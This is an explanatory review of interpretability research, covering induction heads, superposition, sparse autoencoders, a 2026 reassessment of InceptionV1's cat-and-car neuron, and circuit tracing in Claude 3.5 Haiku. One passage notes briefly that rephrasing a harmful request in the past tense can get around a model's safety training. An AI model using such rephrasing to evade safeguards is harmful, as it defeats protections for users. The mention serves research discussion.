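Timing alone doesn't show that induction heads cause in-context learning. Models may learn at that point to combine attention layers in general, which would produce other mechanisms too. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that a head could match against the previous token without relying on an earlier layer. One-layer models then also learned to use context, and larger models did so earlier than they had with the original architecture. The researchers also deleted heads from trained models and found that induction heads accounted for almost all the in-context learning in small attention-only models.

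The causal evidence covers only small models. For small models with layers of neurons as well as attention layers, the researchers considered the results of deleting heads only suggestive that induction heads produce most in-context learning. They deleted no heads in their full-scale models, so the evidence there was mainly correlational and came from about 15 snapshots of each training run.

In a 40-layer model, Olsson and colleagues found induction heads that did more than copy. When a sentence was repeated in another language, one head attended to the corresponding words in the earlier version. Another worked on lists with lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number indicates the kinds of word in the line. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same kinds of word. These examples make it plausible that similar heads account for much of what large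 models learn from context, but Olsson and colleagues called their evidence preliminary and indirect.

### Other heads matter more for learning from examples

People often use "in-context learning" more narrowly, to mean picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should output "Cairo", which it can't copy from the prompt. In 2023, two groups found heads whose combined output encodes the task. Adding this output, called a function vector, to the model's computation can make the model do the task without useful examples. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found that some of these heads were not induction heads.

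Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Heads that score high on one test also tend to score fairly high on the other, so some of the harm from deleting induction heads could come from deleting function vector heads. To separate the effects, they deleted induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function vector heads, and vice versa. In models with over a billion parameters, deleting function vector heads substantially reduced accuracy on example-based tasks, while deleting induction heads reduced it about as little as deleting random heads did.

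In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally, so the result from small models did not carry over to large ones. The result also depended on the measure used. In the larger models, induction heads still mattered more for the difference in loss between early and late tokens, the measure Olsson and colleagues had used.

Many function vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt conjectured that learning induction helps models develop the more complex function vector mechanism, and suggested removing induction heads during training to test this.

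In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a billion parameters but excluded from the loss every token that completed a pair of tokens that had already appeared in the passage. These made up 31.7% of all tokens, and excluding them removed most of the training pressure to copy. After 5,000 steps, the model repeated random sequences with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for a normally trained model. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens excluded at random, reached 93.5%.

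The model still learned tasks like the one about capitals. At the end of training, it averaged 19.5% accuracy on 34 such tasks, against 20.6% for the normal model. When the researchers kept the right answer out of the examples, it scored 22.1% and the normal model 15.1%. It learned these tasks at about the same time as the normal model, but without the abrupt change in training.

Learning from examples therefore doesn't require strong induction heads to form suddenly. The experiment doesn't entirely rule out that induction heads are a step toward this ability, because the model still had some, though they were fewer and weaker, and the main results come from a single training run of each kind.

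### Why training produces induction heads

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for the conditions under which the heads form. They found that the number of training steps required is about

U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the number of passages in each batch and C is the length of each passage in tokens. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, the heads should appear after about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps by 23% but increases the number of tokens by 55%, so the window that Olsson and colleagues saw depended on their settings. The formula fits the observations closely and an engineer can use it before training, but like the scaling laws it comes from experiments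 and doesn't explain its own exponents.

Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text to see which properties of text matter for the formation of induction heads. They varied how often a token reappears within a passage and how reliably the same token follows it each time. Reliability mattered more. Induction heads formed when 10% of positions held a reappearing token and the same token followed it 90% of the time. They didn't form when the two percentages were reversed, although the number of repeated pairs was the same.

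Repetition alone wasn't enough either. When each token in the text was otherwise independent of the one before, the heads did not form even at the highest rates of repetition, at least by the main measure.

The data does not seem to cause induction heads to form abruptly. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced induction heads to the training passages that contributed most to them and found those passages spread evenly throughout training. The heads kept developing even when the researchers hid 95% of the samples in the window where the heads normally appear. The researchers conclude that small contributions accumulate until the mechanism forms.

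*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) mathematically analyses a model in which gradient descent alone can produce such a jump. The model receives a list of labelled items and has to give the label of one of them. Each item is represented by D numbers, and the model has two attention layers and 28D² weights. The paper proves that training can change these weights in only 19 independent ways, however large D is.

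The proof relies on symmetry, as did the theorem about waves in modular addition. If the items are random and no direction in their representation is special, rotating them all together doesn't change the data's statistics. Nothing in the data then makes gradient descent favor one direction over another, so each block of weights can contain only a few simple patterns.

In experiments, only three of the 19 quantities grew large, and together they make up an induction head. The first makes each label attend to the item before it, the second makes the final item attend to the label that now carries a matching item, and the third outputs that label. Training only these three gave nearly the same learning curve. Muşat and colleagues proved that the three quantities grow in a fixed order, and that the total time this takes grows as the square of the context length.

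This account explains more than a fitted curve because it derives the mechanism from the task and the training method. But it assumes that the weights start at zero and that every training step uses the entire data distribution, and the result about timing also assumes that only the three quantities can change. Its prediction about length is also the opposite of the finding on natural text, where induction heads formed in fewer steps when passages were longer. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another artificial task. Longer passages make the right token harder to find, but in natural text they also contain more repeated pairs and give the model more tokens per step.

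### An ability that can disappear

A mechanism that forms during training may not last. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) repeated an earlier experiment in which small networks learned to use labelled examples in their input, but trained them for much longer than the original 500,000 steps. The ability faded and the networks relied instead on associations stored in their weights, even when the input always contained enough information to solve the task. The training loss continued to fall as this happened.

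In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that the strategy that eventually replaces in-context learning is a hybrid of in-context and in-weights learning. It competes with in-context learning but also shares some of its circuits. In their set-up, in-context learning couldn't emerge quickly unless its eventual replacement was slowly developing too. They used this finding to find a set-up in which in-context learning lasts, which is better evidence for their account than a description of one training run.

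A falling loss therefore doesn't show that a network still uses the mechanism researchers found in it earlier. They would have to check again after further training.

### Singular learning theory

Developmental interpretability is the study of how structure forms inside a network during training. Many of its researchers use singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks, where many weight settings can perform equally well. Bayesian learning gives every possible weight setting a probability that depends on how well it fits the data, rather than following a single path through the settings.

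Consider a region of weights around one solution. Its free energy is approximately

F = nL + c ln n

where n is the number of samples, L is the solution's loss, and c is a number called the local learning coefficient. Nearly all the probability goes to the region with the lowest F.

The formula follows from how much of the region fits the data well. With n samples, a weight setting keeps a substantial probability only if its loss is within about 1/n of the best in the region. By the definition of c, the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the best shrinks roughly as ε^c. The region's total probability is therefore proportional to e^(−nL) × n^(−c), and minus the logarithm of this is F. (The full formula has some smaller terms.)

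For a single weight with loss w², the loss stays below ε only if w is within √ε of zero, so c is ½. For a loss of w⁴, c is ¼, and a weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to c. In the two-weight network discussed earlier, with loss ½(s − ab)², one weight can rise while the other falls without changing the loss, so c is ½ instead of 1. A low coefficient means many nearby settings work about equally well, and in this sense the solution is simple.

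Suppose a simple solution has a loss that is higher by 0.01 than a more complex one, but a coefficient that is lower by 20. With n samples, the complex solution gains 0.01n from its better fit and loses 20 ln n from its complexity. These balance near n = 19,800, and the more probable solution changes quickly around that point. If we ignore smaller terms, the simple solution is about 9 million times as probable at 18,000 samples, while the complex one is about 500 million times as probable at 22,000. Learning can therefore proceed in sudden stages even though the amount of data grows steadily.

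In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues looked for such stages in ordinary training. They estimated the coefficient by running a random search near the current weights and measuring the average rise in loss. A small rise indicates a low coefficient. They drew a boundary between stages wherever the coefficient's curve flattened, then checked what had changed inside the network. The table shows the stages for a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million weights.

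| Training steps | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learns which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | It learns common phrases and starts to use word position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token strengthen |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and in-context learning improves |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

A smaller transformer trained on regression problems also went through five stages. It first ignored its context, then learned to use it, and later got worse on unusually large inputs. Training runs from other random starting weights went through similar stages.

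The method has an advantage over the progress measures for modular addition, which researchers could define only after working out the finished mechanism. The coefficient can show that something has changed before anyone knows what it is, but researchers still have to identify the change.

Watanabe's theorem is about Bayesian learning, so it may not apply to gradient descent. In the example above, all the probability can move to the complex solution once there is enough data, but gradient descent has to reach that solution step by step and might never do so. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) notes that researchers have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but that its relation to the stages of ordinary training is a conjecture. Hoogland and colleagues also write that the general connection is not yet understood.

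*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) treats Bayesian learning as an idealised model of training, uses it to derive predictions about stages of training, and tests them on real networks. A 2023 experiment gives this approach some support. In small networks, Bayesian learning and gradient descent both moved abruptly between solutions, and the estimated coefficient changed suddenly at the same time.

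The reply is reasonable, since idealised models are common in science, but it means the theory has to be judged by its tests. The evidence from the language model again shows only that the changes coincided in time, and Hoogland and colleagues say that future work should look for a causal link. They did not use the formula to predict when induction heads would form. The coefficient also fell during the third stage, whereas it rises in the standard example of a switch. A fall is compatible with the formula if the loss stays the same, but they consider a full explanation an open problem.

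### Does interpretability only describe?

In *Position* (June 2026), Biderman, Khan and colleagues argue that most mechanistic interpretability is descriptive, because it identifies what a trained model computes without addressing why the model developed that computation. They want theories that let people predict a model's properties before training ends, intervene when training goes wrong, and eventually design training to produce the properties they want.

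One example is neurons that respond only to a particular class of image. Researchers thought studying them was a promising way to understand networks, but then found that the neurons harmed performance. Later work explained them as leftovers from early training, which researchers had mistaken for something important because they had studied only finished networks.

The evidence linking induction heads to in-context learning is mixed. Biderman and colleagues count induction heads as a success for the study of training because many experiments have confirmed the link. But Şahin and colleagues weakened it by suppressing copying, and Yin and Steinhardt found that other heads contribute most to performance on example-based tasks. It took experiments on training to reveal how weak the link was, so these findings still support Biderman and colleagues' recommendation to study training, although induction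 heads are a weaker example of its success than they suggest.

Descriptions of mechanisms have helped researchers study how those mechanisms form. Aoyama and colleagues could ask when induction heads form only because others had already described them and provided a test for them. Muşat and colleagues likewise knew from earlier descriptions which mechanism their equations had to produce. Deletion experiments also go beyond description, because they test a causal claim about how the finished model works.

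The finished model also matters for safety because it is the one people use. Someone deciding whether to release it needs to know what it will do, and a theory of why training usually produces a certain mechanism may not show whether a particular model has it. Biderman and colleagues accept that repairs after training are often necessary, but point out that these repairs are fragile. For example, further training on harmless data can undo a model's safety training, and rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense can get around it.

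Their criticism is most convincing where researchers generalise from one network. Most studies of circuits examine a single model, often at a single point in training. In work the paper cites, Tigges and colleagues followed circuits across training and across models of different sizes. The overall mechanisms stayed much the same, but the components that carried them out changed considerably. A claim about what one neuron detects may therefore hold for one snapshot but not the next, even if both solve the task in the same way.

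## The cat-and-car neuron and the dispute over the units of explanation

Researchers can also reinterpret a neuron that has not changed. The best-known example is in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. To find out what a neuron detects, researchers collect the photographs that activate it most and generate artificial images that activate it even more. Many of InceptionV1's neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve or a dog's head. But neuron 55 in layer 4e responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, according to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*.

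In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues presented the cat-and-car neuron as polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Such neurons make circuits hard to read. A large positive weight from a wheel detector to another neuron means that wheels count as evidence for whatever the second neuron detects. The same weight from a neuron that detects both cats and cars could mean that cats are evidence, that cars are, or that both are.

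They also showed a circuit in which a car detector passed its signal to neurons in the next layer that mainly detected dogs. They suggested that this let the network use fewer neurons. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture, so the two could share neurons without much confusion, and later neurons could recover the car from the pattern of activity. They called this superposition.

### Five features in two dimensions

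The superposition hypothesis became the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons. It holds that networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting features share them. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues built a toy model to see whether gradient descent would ever produce such an arrangement. The input x is a list of numbers, one per feature, with zero meaning that the feature is absent. The model has to compress this list into a shorter one, h, and then reconstruct the original:

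h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Both steps use the same weights W, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is the squared difference between x and x′, with some features counting more than others.

With five features and only two numbers in the middle, the features the model kept depended on how often each one was absent, which is called sparsity. When every feature was always present, the model kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and discarded the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the model kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. Larger versions produced triangles, tetrahedra and other regular shapes.

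The pentagon shows the benefit and risk of sharing in a network. Neighbouring features are 72° apart, so each one also registers on its neighbours at about 0.31 of its strength. Negative constants in b can cancel this. The table shows the output when one or two features are present, with the weights and constants set so that the network reproduces a single full-strength feature exactly. Features are numbered in order around the pentagon.

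| Features present | Output |
|---|---|
| 1 | Feature 1, at the right strength |
| 1 and 2 | Features 1 and 2, each 45% too strong |
| 1 and 3 | Only feature 2, at 45% of full strength |

In the last row, the model misses both features that are present and reports one that isn't. Such errors matter little if they are rare. When each feature is present 10% of the time, two or more occur together in only 8% of inputs. When each is present half the time, that figure rises to 81%, and sharing is no longer worthwhile.

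The toy model shows that gradient descent can produce superposition when features are sparse, but not that it does so in networks trained on photographs or text. The two numbers in the middle also aren't ordinary neurons, because they can be negative. Elhage and colleagues used ordinary neurons in another version, and some of these also handled several features. Superposition would lead to polysemantic neurons, but a neuron could look polysemantic for other reasons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

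Some of the best evidence that features share space in language models comes from work on scaling laws. According to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*, Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore modified the toy model to control how much features overlapped. With little overlap, the model stored common features and dropped rare ones, and its error followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did too. With a lot of overlap, the model stored every feature, and the error came from interference between them. This error fell roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the model's width, almost regardless of how common each feature was.

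The 1/m comes from geometry. If two vectors of length 1 point in random directions in m dimensions, the square of their overlap averages 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference. The researchers examined the output layers of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The models represented all tokens, and the overlaps between tokens shrank as predicted. The models' error fell as width increased, with an exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1, so doubling the width cut the error by about 47%.

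This derives a scaling law from a mechanism, which few theories do, but it explains little about neurons. A model that represents tens of thousands of tokens in a few thousand dimensions has to let their vectors overlap. The later dispute was mostly about a separate question, whether a model's neurons also combine unrelated concepts.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features share neurons, researchers need some way to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to rewrite the activations of the first as a combination of a few features from a long list. It takes the activations x of one layer, computes a strength f for each feature, and reconstructs x from these strengths:

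f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term of the loss penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, weighted by λ. Each column of W₂ gives the direction of one feature. Its length is fixed because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the feature strengths and lengthening the columns to compensate.

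In the pentagon, an activation that points exactly along feature 1 can be written as feature 1 with a strength of 1, or as its neighbours, features 2 and 5, with a strength of 1.62 each. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is λ for the single feature and 3.24λ for the pair, so training favours the single feature. However, the penalty also makes the strength that minimises the loss slightly too small. With λ = 0.2, it is 0.9 instead of 1.

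In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. The autoencoder they studied most closely had 4,096 features. A human rater scored neurons and features out of 14 for interpretability. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Some features responded to Arabic script or DNA sequences.

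The number of features depended on the size of the autoencoder, however. A small one had a single feature for Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A larger one had three, one each for letters, digits and strings that encode ordinary text. Researchers choose the number of features when they set the autoencoder's size, whereas the network they are studying already has a definite number of neurons.

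Other critics think the method's results do not justify its complexity. In the commentary *Methodological disaster zone*, Chris Potts of Stanford describes training sparse autoencoders as more art than science. He also points to AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts inside language models and steering their output, on which sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines.

Researchers typically score a feature automatically by having a language model describe it from passages that activate it, then testing whether the description predicts where else it will activate. In 2025, another group checked whether such scores measure anything that a network has learned. They trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which can't do anything useful, and found that the features scored much like those from trained transformers.

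Each token enters a transformer as its own list of numbers, and random layers still treat different tokens differently. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that activates on the word "cat" and is accurately described as "the word cat", even though the network has learned nothing about cats. The researchers proposed that the text may already have the structure of superposition, which random layers preserve, or that random layers may add to it.

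The researchers didn't conclude that all such features are worthless, since some features of trained models clearly came from learned computation. But an average score can't show how many did. They recommended comparing interpretability results with a null model, a case where the method should find nothing of interest. The same advice applies to claims about neurons.

### A second look at the neuron

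Sparse autoencoders were an answer to polysemantic neurons, and the standard example of such a neuron was the cat-and-car neuron. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that he and his colleagues had misread it. He says the neuron detects V shapes. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. He had seen the grid of pictures hundreds of times without asking what single feature they might share.

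The new interpretation can be checked on pictures that are neither cats nor cars. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes. The neuron doesn't respond to a dobermann's muzzle or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. An arbitrary mixture of cats and cars would not explain the responses to the flames or the pool table, so these responses are better evidence for the new interpretation than a clever new label would be.

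Head Topics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as their common feature. That is a weaker claim than saying it detects only the shape. One could measure the difference by comparing the neuron's response to plain Vs with its response to cats and cars with rounded-off outlines.

He also rejects the original example of superposition, in which a car signal spread over dog neurons. He now says that no later neuron recovers the car from that combination, and that the circuit was ordinary generalisation. To his knowledge, nobody has published another circuit that would serve as an example. The lack of one is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the field largely moved on to sparse autoencoders and may not have searched very hard.

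The rest of Cammarata's case about InceptionV1 comes from retraining it. Almost no neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, which he attributes to a design that made the later layers overflow and to weak tools that made them look worse. He retrained the model with architectural improvements that other engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were then easy to interpret.

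He trained versions of this model across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons forces unrelated concepts to share them, the smallest versions should have had the most mixed neurons. He found instead that their neurons covered broader categories. One neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger model had separate neurons for each kind.

This counts against superposition in image classifiers, but superposition may be more useful in a language model, which has to handle names, idioms, programming languages and facts that rarely occur together. The toy model showed the most superposition when features were numerous and sparse. The language-model results therefore matter more for his general claim.

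### What the percentages measure

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative ends of a neuron's activity) have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

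He also returned to GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret 1.7% of them by its most lenient measure. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times.

| Model and year | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | An automatic explanation predicted the neuron's activity well | 1.7% of all neurons |
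| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | The neuron had one main meaning | About 70% of 500 neurons |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | The pole had one main job, perhaps with related offshoots | About 90% of poles |

The 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, as the blog thezvi also points out. They come from different models, and the criterion changed even for GPT-2 XL. In 2023, one language model wrote an explanation of each neuron, another used it to predict the neuron's activity, and the researchers scored the explanation by comparing the predictions with the real activity. The 1.7% were neurons whose explanations scored above 0.7, the level at which an explanation accounts for about half the variation in activity.

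One neuron in Cammarata's examples responds strongly to the *Titanic*, and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the time. It has one main function by the 2026 criterion, but it could get a low score by the 2023 criterion, because an explanation that mentioned only the *Titanic* would fail to predict the weaker responses. A better tool might raise that score without any change in what people mean by "interpretable", but the published percentages don't separate the effect of better tools from the effect of a changed definition.

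Counting poles also gives a different figure from counting neurons. If 90% of poles had one main job and the two poles of a neuron were independent, both poles would have one main job in 81% of neurons. Even in those neurons, the two jobs could be unrelated.

Sampling error is a minor problem by comparison, about four percentage points either way for a random sample of 500 neurons. The counting criteria matter more, because someone has to decide how weak an activation can be before it stops counting and whether two closely related idioms in different languages are one thing or two. Cammarata acknowledges this in a long footnote. In small samples he examined closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only their strong activations. He included a rough number in the essay because early reviewers felt unanchored without one, and he advises against treating it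 as precise.

### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata's more interesting claim is that different things end up in one neuron through a process he calls recursive generalisation, which he compares to a tree branch sprouting smaller branches. One language-model neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step followed from the one before, though the combination might seem arbitrary to someone who saw only the finished neuron.

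This is a claim about learning because it says that networks group things only by similarity. Superposition requires a second principle, by which a network short of neurons groups unrelated things that seldom occur together. If recursive generalisation is at work, the pairing found in a neuron reflects something the network has learned, whereas under superposition many other pairings would serve equally well, so the particular one found conveys almost no information.

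The two accounts therefore differ on what should happen during training. Under recursive generalisation, a neuron's new responses should be similar to its existing ones when they first appear. Cammarata says he has seen this everywhere he has looked, including when he retrained InceptionV1 with its original design and followed the least legible neurons he could find. He and his colleagues proposed the idea in a 2021 paper but had not yet watched neurons develop during training. Another test would be to train the same network from several random starts. Pairings based on similarity should recur across runs, while arbitrary ones should mostly differ.

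A determined observer can find a similarity between almost any two things, but some of Cammarata's examples are hard to dismiss on those grounds. He found a neuron in a leading language model that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Base64 strings and some Bengali. When he decoded the strings, they contained words with "pr". That connection follows from the encoding and doesn't depend on the observer. He also suggests that a neuron might track a feeling of righteousness about a bargain that outperforms an expensive product, which would be harder to verify.

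A null model would help here too. One could mix the strongest examples from two randomly chosen neurons, present them as if they came from one, and count how often a person or an AI tool finds a single theme. If that happened often, the 90% figure would be much less impressive. One could also run the audit on a copy of Qwen3-32B with random weights, because its neurons might respond to particular tokens for the same reason that autoencoders found "cat".

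### Reactions to the essay

The essay drew high praise, including from people outside interpretability research. Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised it and that an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history". Two days later, in *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, welcomed it enthusiastically but cautioned that Cammarata might be wrong, or might be right about the neurons and wrong about what follows from them.

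Specialists were less enthusiastic. According to a post that thezvi quotes, interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, said only that the essay was fine. Neel Nanda called it interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. He thinks Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK.

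Cammarata answers in the essay that it matters little where one draws the line, and much more why things share a neuron. This is partly fair, since a neuron for the *Titanic* and steam engines is a smaller obstacle than one for cats and tax law, even if a strict rater would call both polysemantic. But his answer then depends on his evidence about learning, which so far consists largely of individual cases.

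Nanda's other objection is that a neuron's effect depends on which others are active with it, which would be true even if every neuron had one clear meaning. In his deliberately absurd example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects and one for socks fire together as part of a plan to take over the world. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and describing each neuron separately doesn't show which pairs matter.

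The network that learned modular addition supports his view. Most of its neurons were unusually easy to interpret, with a single frequency each, but a list of those frequencies wouldn't have shown how the network combined them to add.

Cammarata argues that the whole network may be easier to understand than any one part of it. Each identified neuron narrows down what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword, and larger models have more specialised neurons that are easier to recognise. He thinks this is a better approach to a topic like deception than searching for a single deception feature, because the parts that produce deceptive behaviour probably have important structure of their own. He also suggests that studying neurons directly might be most of what interpretability needs, but he labels this idea highly speculative.

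Potts called the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. *Media Monitor* also reports that Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals are understood and thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. His estimate doesn't contradict the 90% figure, because his covers a model's inner workings as a whole and the 90% concerns whether individual neurons have a main job. Cammarata has accepted that some readers took his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

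The evidence is also hard for others to judge. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and leaves the details of the language-model results to a technical companion paper, which IBTimes UK described in October as still to come. After the 30 October revision, Head Topics reported that the research had not been peer reviewed and quoted Steven Boykey Sidley, a visiting professor at Rhodes University, urging caution until other scientists had validated it.

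### Groups of neurons and curved shapes

The unit of explanation could also be a small group of neurons that work together, rather than a single neuron or an autoencoder feature. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looks for such groups without specifying in advance what they should do. In Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, the method found thousands of them, for tasks including grammatical agreement, fixed phrases, copying and arithmetic. This supports Cammarata's view that researchers can learn a lot from the original neurons without first training an autoencoder.

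It also shows that the approach does not yet work on most new prompts. A group counted as an explanation only if it was both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour within at least one layer. Groups of at most 128 neurons passed these tests on 10.3% of new prompts. The other prompts may need larger groups, a better search, or a different unit.

Goodfire itself is pursuing several other units of explanation. Its research listed for May 2026 includes work on interpreting a model's parameters and on whether sparse autoencoders can capture the geometry of its representations. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, discusses concept manifolds, which are curves or surfaces in a network's activations along which a concept varies. In modular addition, for example, the numbers vary around a circle. Balsam regards the idea as generalising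 the assumption that features are straight directions, not rejecting it. An autoencoder may cover such a circle with many separate features, each for a small arc. Every feature could score well for interpretability even if the full list didn't show that they formed a circle.

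## Tracing computations in a large language model

Even a correct list of a model's units wouldn't show how the model combines them to produce an answer. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing those combinations. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic had released five months earlier.

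One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The output is the same either way, so the researchers had to look at the model's intermediate steps.

### A copy of the model with readable parts

A transformer's attention layers alternate with layers of neurons, which process the information at each position. A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network. A transcoder instead approximates a step of the computation by taking the same input as a layer of neurons and learning to predict that layer's output, again from a few active features. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders in 2024 because a typical autoencoder feature combines the activity of many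 neurons, which makes it hard to trace one feature's effect on another.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the model's activations at one layer and contributes to the output of that layer and all later ones:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = V₁→ℓ a₁ + V₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Vℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the input at layer ℓ, a_ℓ lists the strengths of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted output of the layer's neurons. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training reduces the squared prediction error plus a penalty on each active feature. The penalty is proportional to tanh(c·v·a), where a is the feature's strength, v is the size of its output weights and c is a constant. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty is hardly larger for a very strong feature than for a fairly strong one. This makes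 training less likely to set feature strengths too low, a problem noted earlier for autoencoders.

The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token. Replacing all the layers of neurons with a transcoder's predictions gives a replacement model. For a small research model with 18 layers, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of test cases. The researchers left out tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence, so the test excluded many easy cases. For Haiku, they reported a transcoder prediction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model, so there is little reason to expect a better match.

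The copy disagrees with the original half the time, so it can't reliably explain a particular answer. The researchers therefore corrected it separately for each prompt. They measured its prediction error at every layer and position and added that error back as a constant. They also reused the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others. The corrected copy, called the local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the copy computes the answer in the same way.

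### From copy to graph

With the attention patterns fixed, the total input to a feature t is a simple sum over the earlier parts of the computation:

input to t = Σ a_s w_st

Here a_s is the strength of an earlier feature s, and w_st is its effect on t per unit of strength. For example, a feature with strength 2 and a weight of 1.5 contributes 3. In an attribution graph, each contribution is an arrow. The nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the likely outputs and the error terms. Arrows lead out of the error nodes but not into them, because nothing in the copy explains where the errors come from.

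Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. To decide which to keep, the researchers ignored the arrows' signs and rescaled them so that those entering each node added up to 1. With these shares in a table A, the influence of every node on every other through paths of any length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

If one node supplies 60% of the input to the output node, and a second node supplies half of the first one's input, the path from the second through the first adds 0.3 to the second node's influence on the output. The researchers kept the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then removed the weakest arrows between them. This typically left a tenth of the nodes and one arrow in 500. They then manually grouped features with similar roles.

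In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The graph also had a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the two-step reasoning existed alongside a shortcut.

A graph describes the copy, so the researchers tested the graph by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, Haiku named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

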